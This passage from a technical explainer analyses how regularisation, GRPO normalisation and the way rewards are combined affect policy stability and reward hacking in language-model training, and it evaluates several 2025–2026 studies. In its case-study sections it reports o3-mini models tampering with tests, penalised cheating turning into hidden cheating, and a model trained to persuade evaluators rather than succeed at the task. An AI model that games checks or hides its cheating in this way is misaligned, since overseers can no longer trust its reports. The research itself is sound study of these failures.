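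*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) nevertheless argues that neither version, nor the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, stops a model from settling on a few ways of solving problems, because different strategies rarely earn exactly equal rewards in practice.

Some penalties still leave the policy discontinuous. A total variation penalty grows by a fixed amount for each unit of probability that moves, so the policy moves either all of an action's probability or none of it. In the running example, with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, this replaces one large jump with three smaller ones. The probability of A is 0 at a weight of 0.49, 1/3 at 0.499, 2/3 at 0.501 and 1 at 0.51.

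A chi-squared penalty, based on squared differences from the reference probabilities, makes the policy continuous. But it can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, which removes information needed to mix specialists. Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case that has no penalty. One specialist always picks its favourite response, and the other always picks a different one. One of the two remaining responses is the best compromise, but the specialists behave the same way whichever it is. Shi and colleagues prove that reliable mixing needs a penalty that becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero. Both directions of KL divergence have this property, but total variation and chi-squared don't.

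### Planning against a changed reward

Regularisation also has an interpretation as protection against errors in the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then lowers the reward of each action by Δ(a) to hurt the agent as much as possible. In each state, the opponent's choice must satisfy

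$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta(a)}{\beta}\right) \le 1$$

To lower some rewards, the opponent has to raise others. The worst case for a given policy is Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which lowers the reward of every action that the policy chooses more often than the reference model does. In the running example with a weight of 0.51, a uniform reference model and β = 1, the game has this solution:

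| Action | Probability | Original reward | Worst-case change | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 5.1 | −0.33 | 4.77 |
| B | 38% | 4.9 | −0.13 | 4.77 |
| C | 15% | 4.0 | +0.77 | 4.77 |

The changed rewards are equal, so the agent would gain nothing by switching actions. Its average reward is at least 4.77 under every change that the constraint allows. An agent that always chose A could get almost as little as 4.0, because the opponent could lower A's reward by up to log 3, about 1.1. With β = 0.1, the opponent is much weaker, and the worst-case change to A is only −0.10.

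This guarantee limits how much reward a fixed policy can lose when the reward function changes, while Xu's bound limits how far a newly optimised policy would move.

Brekelmans and colleagues build on several earlier versions of the result. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine used a plain entropy bonus, which leaves the reference model out of the constraint. The original reward then falls outside the protected set, and a stronger bonus can appear to make the policy less robust. Including a uniform reference model fixes both problems without changing the optimal policy. Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor started with the reward changes they wanted to protect against and derived the penalty from them. For KL divergence, their protected set is smaller, but the worst-case objective is the same.

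*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) tested the idea by training simulated robots on deliberately altered rewards and measuring their performance on the true ones. For both a pendulum and a running robot, some entropy bonus improved performance, but too large a bonus made it worse.

### What the penalties cost and what they can't fix

A regularised policy gives up some reward. In the running example at a weight of 0.51, the average effective reward is 5.08 at α = 0.1 and 4.85 at α = 1, compared with 5.1 for always choosing A. Xu also warns that the output can become less decisive. A policy that spreads its probability may produce flawed or fabricated content if the reward model scores such content almost as highly as a good answer.

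The downside of a KL penalty depends on what the reference model can already do. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million attempts, and that response scores 1 point more than any other. The best policy gives it 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. The stronger penalty loses most of the benefit if the response is a correct proof that the model rarely finds, but it prevents most of the damage if the high score is an error in the reward, as with the emoji-filled harmful answers that Fluri and colleagues describe. No value of β can distinguish these cases, because the formula uses only the response's score and its reference probability.

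*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar limit when an automatic checker makes random mistakes. In its model of training without a KL penalty, the share of bad responses goes to 0 or 1, depending on whether the checker is better or worse than chance. With any positive KL coefficient β, the share instead settles at a single stable value between 0 and 1, but that value can be arbitrarily close to 1 when β is small.

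A third objection is that the KL penalty works against the objective instead of correcting it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected return objective itself pushes the policy towards a single outcome, so a KL penalty prevents collapse only with careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy learns to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the running example, moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 would then raise the probability of A only from 35% to 36%. However, the policy would also produce a lot of mediocre output, since it would choose C 29% of the time.

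The formulas also assume that the policy can be any probability distribution. With a binary reward and a very small β, the ideal KL-regularised policy produces only valid responses but keeps the reference model's proportions among them, so it stays varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which choose each token using only the previous one, so they can't represent this ideal policy. For all eight random base models, validity approached 100% while entropy fell towards zero. A different bigram policy came much closer to the ideal distribution, but only 43% of its output was valid. The KL objective can therefore favour a narrow policy when the network can't represent a varied one that is equally valid.

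### Penalty strength in practice

Published experiments with language models mostly use weak penalties. With unrescaled rewards and β = 0.005, a reward lead of 0.012 multiplies a response's odds against another by ten. At β = 0.04, the required lead is 0.09. A correct answer normally leads a wrong one by one point, so penalties of this size can smooth only choices between responses with nearly equal rewards.

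Stronger penalties often reduce performance. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the penalty on tokens that the model already predicted with fairly high confidence. The model scored 26.6 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with no penalty, 29.4 with a coefficient of 0.001 and 26.2 with 0.005. Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model began to repeat itself. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed later with a coefficient of 0.04, an earlier setting in a widely used training library, but was clearly less accurate than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. In *ARMOR* (2026), a coefficient of 1.0 held the model close to its weaker starting point, while standard penalties let it concentrate on a few shortcuts already present in the reference model.

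Joarder and colleagues saw the collapse after about 240 steps despite a KL coefficient of 0.005. The extra penalty that delayed it applies only to the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the drop in entropy. It limits movement away from the policy that generated the current batch, not from the original model. These are all research experiments, and large commercial training runs may use different settings.

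GRPO can cancel the smoothing, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation but usually adds the KL penalty separately. Suppose the reference model chooses A and B equally often, the weight on correctness is 0.499, and β is 0.04. With unscaled rewards, B leads by 0.02, and the best policy chooses it 62% of the time. In a large group with equal numbers of A and B, the standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO increases the lead to 2, and the best policy favours B by e⁵⁰ to 1. As the policy moves towards B, the standard deviation shrinks and the rescaled lead grows further. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the penalty can smooth the tie again.

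## What training experiments show about aggregation and instability

Two training runs with nearly the same rewards can produce very different policies for several reasons. The small difference in rewards may have caused a large change in the optimal policy. One of the component rewards may be faulty, which would harm the policy under any combining rule. The policy may have settled on an easy behaviour early and stopped trying better ones, or it may not have trained for long enough. Or the runs may differ only by chance, because each samples different responses. Most published experiments show that the policy changed, but few were designed to find out why.

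### Xu's perturbation runs

Xu tested his theory on a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model based on Qwen2.5-VL. He trained it on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each class. Two runs used the same prompts in the same proportions, but one used a slightly modified safety reward model. A third run kept the original reward models and left out about 200 prompts that annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal. Each change shifted scores on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data. Xu calls the shifts large and takes them as strong evidence that a small change in one reward can alter the whole policy.

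The evidence seems weaker than that. Xu doesn't report how much the modified reward model's scores differed from the original's, and his theorems depend on the largest difference, not the average. He also describes only one run for each condition. He says two software frameworks gave comparable training curves and final performance, which suggests that chance differences were modest, but he gives no figures to compare with the shifts.

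The choice of benchmarks is another difficulty, because two policies can behave almost identically on the training prompts and differently on unfamiliar ones. The rewards during training don't determine how a network responds to other prompts. The model may also have learned from the 200 prompts where to start refusing, so removing them could change many refusals even if no two responses were nearly tied.

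### Case studies with simpler explanations

Xu also applies his theory to other researchers' results. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to write code under a weak grader that checked only whether the tests passed. Attempts to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80%. Under a stronger grader that penalised tampering, the models didn't learn to cheat. Xu attributes the cheating to the weak grader's incomplete reward. This is convincing, but it doesn't involve a jump in the policy, because the two graders score tampering very differently.

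In the follow-up experiment described earlier, a penalty on visible cheating led to hidden cheating. Xu interprets this as a jump in the policy and argues that the direction of a reward change matters more than its size. But a large change in the reward can move the policy a long way even if the optimal policy depends smoothly on the reward.

Tingchen Fu and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at following instructions. According to Xu, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 14% to 28%, while the share of requests on which it met every constraint fell from 16% to 10%. In three other models, that share fell by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. The reward covered only correctness, so instruction-following had a weight of zero, and one would expect modest losses in a skill left out of the reward.

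A study of human feedback by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues suggests that a component reward was faulty. Training made the model better at convincing people but not at the task. Human evaluators rated it 9.4 points higher after training, while its true score fell by 1.8 points.

The most relevant study, by Yiqing Liang and colleagues, varied the mix of datasets in multimodal training. Leaving out one dataset, such as ScienceQA, changed performance on other tests by large and uneven amounts. Xu calls this evidence suggestive, because changing the data mix is a major change to training and nobody knows how large a reward change it amounts to.

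### Why an easy reward can win

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse how a combined reward can rise while the main task suffers. Their model has one prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose the primary reward is for correctness and the auxiliary one is for brevity. The policy chooses between guessing briefly, trying to solve the problem, and a useless response that earns nothing. The first two have these outcomes:

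| Action | Both rewards | Correctness only | Brevity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Solve | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the chance of earning both rewards at once, and ρ is the chance that an attempt to solve the problem succeeds otherwise. The guess always earns the brevity reward, but the attempt sometimes earns nothing.

The theorem covers symmetric rules, which treat the two rewards alike, provided they give a higher combined reward for one success than for none and never give less for two than for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO moves all the probability to guessing, whatever the starting policy. The result describes the average update, without sampling noise.

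The proof compares the two actions outcome by outcome. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, the guess always earns one reward and the attempted solution earns one with probability ρ. For a combining rule f, the guess therefore leads on average by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the guess earns 1.1 and the attempted solution 1.01. A response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the guess also has the higher average advantage at every stage of training. The rest of the proof shows that this lead eventually eliminates the other actions, though this can take a long time. In one calculation, the policy first moved towards solving the problem and took about 10,000 updates to settle on guessing.

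Guessing is the optimal policy for this combined reward, so the theorem doesn't describe a discontinuity or training that gets stuck at a suboptimal policy. GRPO finds the optimal policy, but the reward is wrong because equal weights don't reflect the view that correctness matters more than brevity. With ordinary policy gradients, a developer could fix this by setting the brevity weight below ρ times the correctness weight.

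With GRPO, lower weights are less reliable. If no response in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the brevity weight, as it cancelled the shaping weight in the "Dark Room" study. Li and colleagues calculated the largest brevity weight, as a fraction of the correctness weight, below which training still ends with solving. They took the case where no response can earn both rewards:

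| ρ | No division | GRPO, solving starts at 85% | GRPO, guessing starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A zero means that training ended with guessing at every weight tested, down to 0.001. With ρ = 0.3 and a brevity weight of 0.1, solving earns 0.3 on average and guessing earns 0.1, yet GRPO ends with guessing if guessing starts out common. This is a clear case of early lock-in, because the starting policy determines the result even though the calculation contains no noise.

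### Collapse under different rules

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on difficult mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. In one setting the auxiliary reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens. In the other it was for giving a negative final answer, a deliberately useless reward, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts:

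| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Dr. GRPO, equal weights | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
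| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, most of the failed runs ended up producing only a nine-token answer template with a guessed number. With the other reward, most failed runs gave negative answers almost every time. Neither separate normalisation, as in MO-GRPO, nor leaving out the division, as in Dr. GRPO, prevented the collapse. With a KL penalty, the models still collapsed at a coefficient of 0.01 and hardly learned anything at a coefficient of 1.

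Results were similar on programming tasks. When the auxiliary reward was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, models trained with equal weights learned to write programs that exited immediately. The 4B model's pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.593 when it was trained on correctness alone.

The token limit probably made the mathematics results more severe. Before training, the 4B model's responses averaged 497 tokens, close to the limit of 512, and only 5% were correct. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters also got 5% right with a limit of 512 tokens, which cut short 92% of its responses, but it got 68% right with a limit of 8,192. When Li and colleagues trained this model with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity reward, equal weights lowered its final accuracy only from 71% to 58%. The useless reward for negative answers still reduced it to 4%.

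### A wrong optimum or a trapped policy

The published scores also show whether a collapsed run was at least maximising its own reward. If another trained policy earns more of that reward, the run can't have found the optimum. For the 4B model with the brevity reward, the comparison is:

| Reward in training | Score of the collapsed policy | Best score of a policy that didn't collapse |
|---|---|---|
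| Equal weights of ½ | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.21 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, the collapsed policy scores highest, so the fault was in the formula, which valued a short guess above a long solution. With unequal weights and with the minimum, training failed to find a much better policy that the same network can represent. GRPO's normalisation changes the effective reward, which may partly explain the failure with unequal weights. It can't easily explain the failure with the minimum, which is 1 for a short correct answer and 0 for anything else.

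The Lagrangian run is the strongest evidence of lock-in. Its constraint required at least half of the answers to be short. Once they were, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. But the 4B model kept giving nine-token guesses and finished at 0.222, while the original model had reached 0.634 with the same reward. A model that only guesses almost never produces a worked solution for GRPO to reinforce.

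Lock-in can also lead training to the same outcome even when the optimal policy changes. Li and colleagues varied the weight on negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5 in the 1.7B model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers. Based on the published scores, the model trained only on correctness would get a higher reward than the collapsed one at any weight below about 0.23, so the better of these two policies changes within the tested range.

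### How trust-anchored gating works

The method that avoided collapse, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays auxiliary rewards only when a chosen primary reward, called the anchor, is earned. The combined reward is

$$f = R_{\text{anchor}}\;\frac{1+\sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where the sums run over the auxiliary rewards. With correctness as the anchor and λ = 1 for brevity, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. The principle is the same as in the gated length reward that Liu and colleagues tested for GDPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the policy doesn't change, so normalisation has nothing to amplify. In the two-reward model, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO now converges to solving the problem from any starting policy, for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

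TAG can also choose the anchor automatically. It trains one copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has moved from the original, using reverse KL divergence per token. The reward whose copy moved least becomes the anchor. A shortcut, such as always giving the same answer, is usually something the original model almost never does, so a copy that learns one should have a large reverse KL. Forward KL would be less sensitive to this change because it averages over text from the original model, which hardly ever contains the shortcut, while reverse KL averages over text from the trained copy. In the experiments, the copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so TAG chose correctness every time.

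This choice depends on at least one reward having no such shortcut, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee a match with the true goal. For example, a reward that the model never earns gives every response the same score, so its copy wouldn't move at all. TAG would choose that reward as the anchor, and the gate would then block every other reward. Developers who already know that correctness comes first can skip this step, and the published results test the gate rather than the choice of anchor.

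On the 4B model with the brevity reward, TAG reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for equal weights. Its responses averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than after training on correctness alone, but its pass@4 was about five points lower. In programming, with an auxiliary reward for speed, TAG matched or slightly exceeded correctness-only training, and its programs ran about 11 to 14% faster.

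The results with Meta's Llama models are less favourable to TAG. With a reward for using fewer than 128 tokens, TAG reached 66% accuracy on the 3B model and 63% on the 8B model, compared with 77% for training on correctness alone. The Lagrangian method also stayed above 60% on both models, so TAG wasn't clearly better. This result also shows that a constraint doesn't always lead to collapse.

TAG's weight, λ, was easy to set. In the 1.7B model, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% for λ from 0.25 to 4, compared with 12% for the equal-weights run. The share of short answers varied more, between 43% and 62%.

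### A rising reward with falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, using equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%, because the model had started to give short, well-formatted, wrong answers.

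Yuan and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. First, a sum can't distinguish a correct answer in the wrong format from a wrong answer in the right format. Second, format and length are easier to learn, so responses that satisfy only those two rewards soon fill the groups, and GRPO then has few correct answers to reinforce. The second reason is needed because the first is true of any weighted sum and the rewards hardly conflicted. The length reward was at its maximum for responses of up to 2,800 tokens, so a correct 1,000-token solution in the right format received the highest possible total.

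Their benchmark results support lock-in. The table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, double weight on correctness | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, weights favouring recent progress | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
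| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

Two of the other policies beat the equal-weights GRPO policy on all three measures. No policy can beat one that maximises a sum with positive weights on every term of that sum, so the GRPO run probably hadn't maximised its sum. This isn't conclusive, because the benchmarks differ from the training problems. With the same equal weights, two other training algorithms, GDPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), both kept accuracy at least 15 points higher than GRPO did.

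Yuan and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It gives each reward a priority

$$U_i = \operatorname{softplus}\!\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\left(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\operatorname{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$$

and makes the weights proportional to these priorities. Here μᵢ is the reward's recent mean, μ̄ the average of those means, σᵢ the reward's standard deviation and Δᵢ its latest change. The function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is always positive and rises with x. A reward therefore gains weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

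For example, suppose that 30% of answers are correct, 90% meet each of the other two requirements, and these rates are steady. With the default settings (λ = 1, k_s = k_p = 5), the weights are about 2.6 for correctness and 0.2 for each of the others, a ratio of 13 to 1. The only unequal fixed weights in the comparison had a ratio of 2 to 1. AMRP's higher accuracy may therefore come largely from weighting correctness more heavily, and a fixed ratio nearer 13 to 1 would test this. AMRP also scored about 25 points lower on format and length, so its policy has a lower equal-weights total than the policy it was meant to improve.

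AMRP's gains varied with how much the rewards conflicted. On questions that required citations, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score for correctness and citations from 59.2 to 75.6. On open-ended requests, where scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rose together, it added about half a point.

### How much runs differ by chance

Yuan and colleagues' main results come from single runs with fixed random seeds, so small differences call for caution. In their tests of AMRP's settings, accuracy on the AIME contest problems was 21%, 23%, 27%, 32% and 22% with λ at 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 2. This variation could be real sensitivity to λ or chance, especially since the test has only 30 distinct problems. The fall from 55.9% to 37.5% under equal weights is much harder to attribute to chance, and similar collapses occurred in most of Li and colleagues' runs.

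The *Multi-Reward Hacking* experiments include an accidental repeat. They tested both a plain sum of the rewards and a sum of their logistic transformations. When each reward is 0 or 1, the transformation only rescales and shifts the plain sum, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes, so the two rules give every response the same advantage. Their results were close in most settings. But on Llama-3.1-8B with the brevity reward, the model trained with the transformed rule collapsed to a bare template with an accuracy below 30%, while the model trained with the plain sum learned to reason within 128 tokens and kept an accuracy of at least 55%. Apart from possible rounding differences, this gap was due to chance. Two runs with the same effective reward can therefore behave completely differently, which is the main reason to be cautious about Xu's comparisons.

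In simulations of the three-action model, chance mattered most when guessing and solving earned exactly the same reward and started with equal probabilities. GRPO then settled on guessing with 51% of 1,000 random seeds. When guessing started at 42% and solving at 28%, all 300 seeds led to guessing, so when rewards are tied, a modest difference in the starting policy can outweigh the noise. Chance also affects single long runs. With equal weights and a brevity reward, the 30-billion-parameter model's median response fell from 586 tokens to 9, recovered, and kept oscillating, so its final score depends partly on when training stopped.

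### The missing experiment

A proper test of policy stability would use two behaviours that are easy to tell apart, such as worked solutions and guesses, with weights near the point where their combined rewards are equal. Researchers would then change one component reward by known amounts, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and record the largest and average change over the responses that the trained policies give. They would test several combining rules and repeat every condition, including the one with no change, with several seeds. Four sizes of change (counting zero), five seeds and five rules would take 100 runs, which is feasible with a model of 1.7 billion parameters.

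The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The optimal policy jumped | Behaviour switches near the tie, whichever behaviour was common at the start |
| Early lock-in | The result depends on the starting policy, and another known policy scores higher on the same reward |
| Slow learning | The difference shrinks with longer training |
| Chance | Runs with identical rewards differ as much as runs with changed ones |
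| A faulty component reward | The bad behaviour also appears when training uses that reward alone |

Running the weight sweep in both directions would be the most informative addition. Researchers could train a policy at a high brevity weight and keep training it as they lower the weight in steps, then start from a policy that solves problems and raise the weight in steps. If both policies switch between guessing and solving at the same weight, the optimum has probably moved. If the first keeps guessing at weights where the second keeps solving, the policy's history matters more than the reward, and restoring the old weights after a bad run wouldn't restore the old behaviour.
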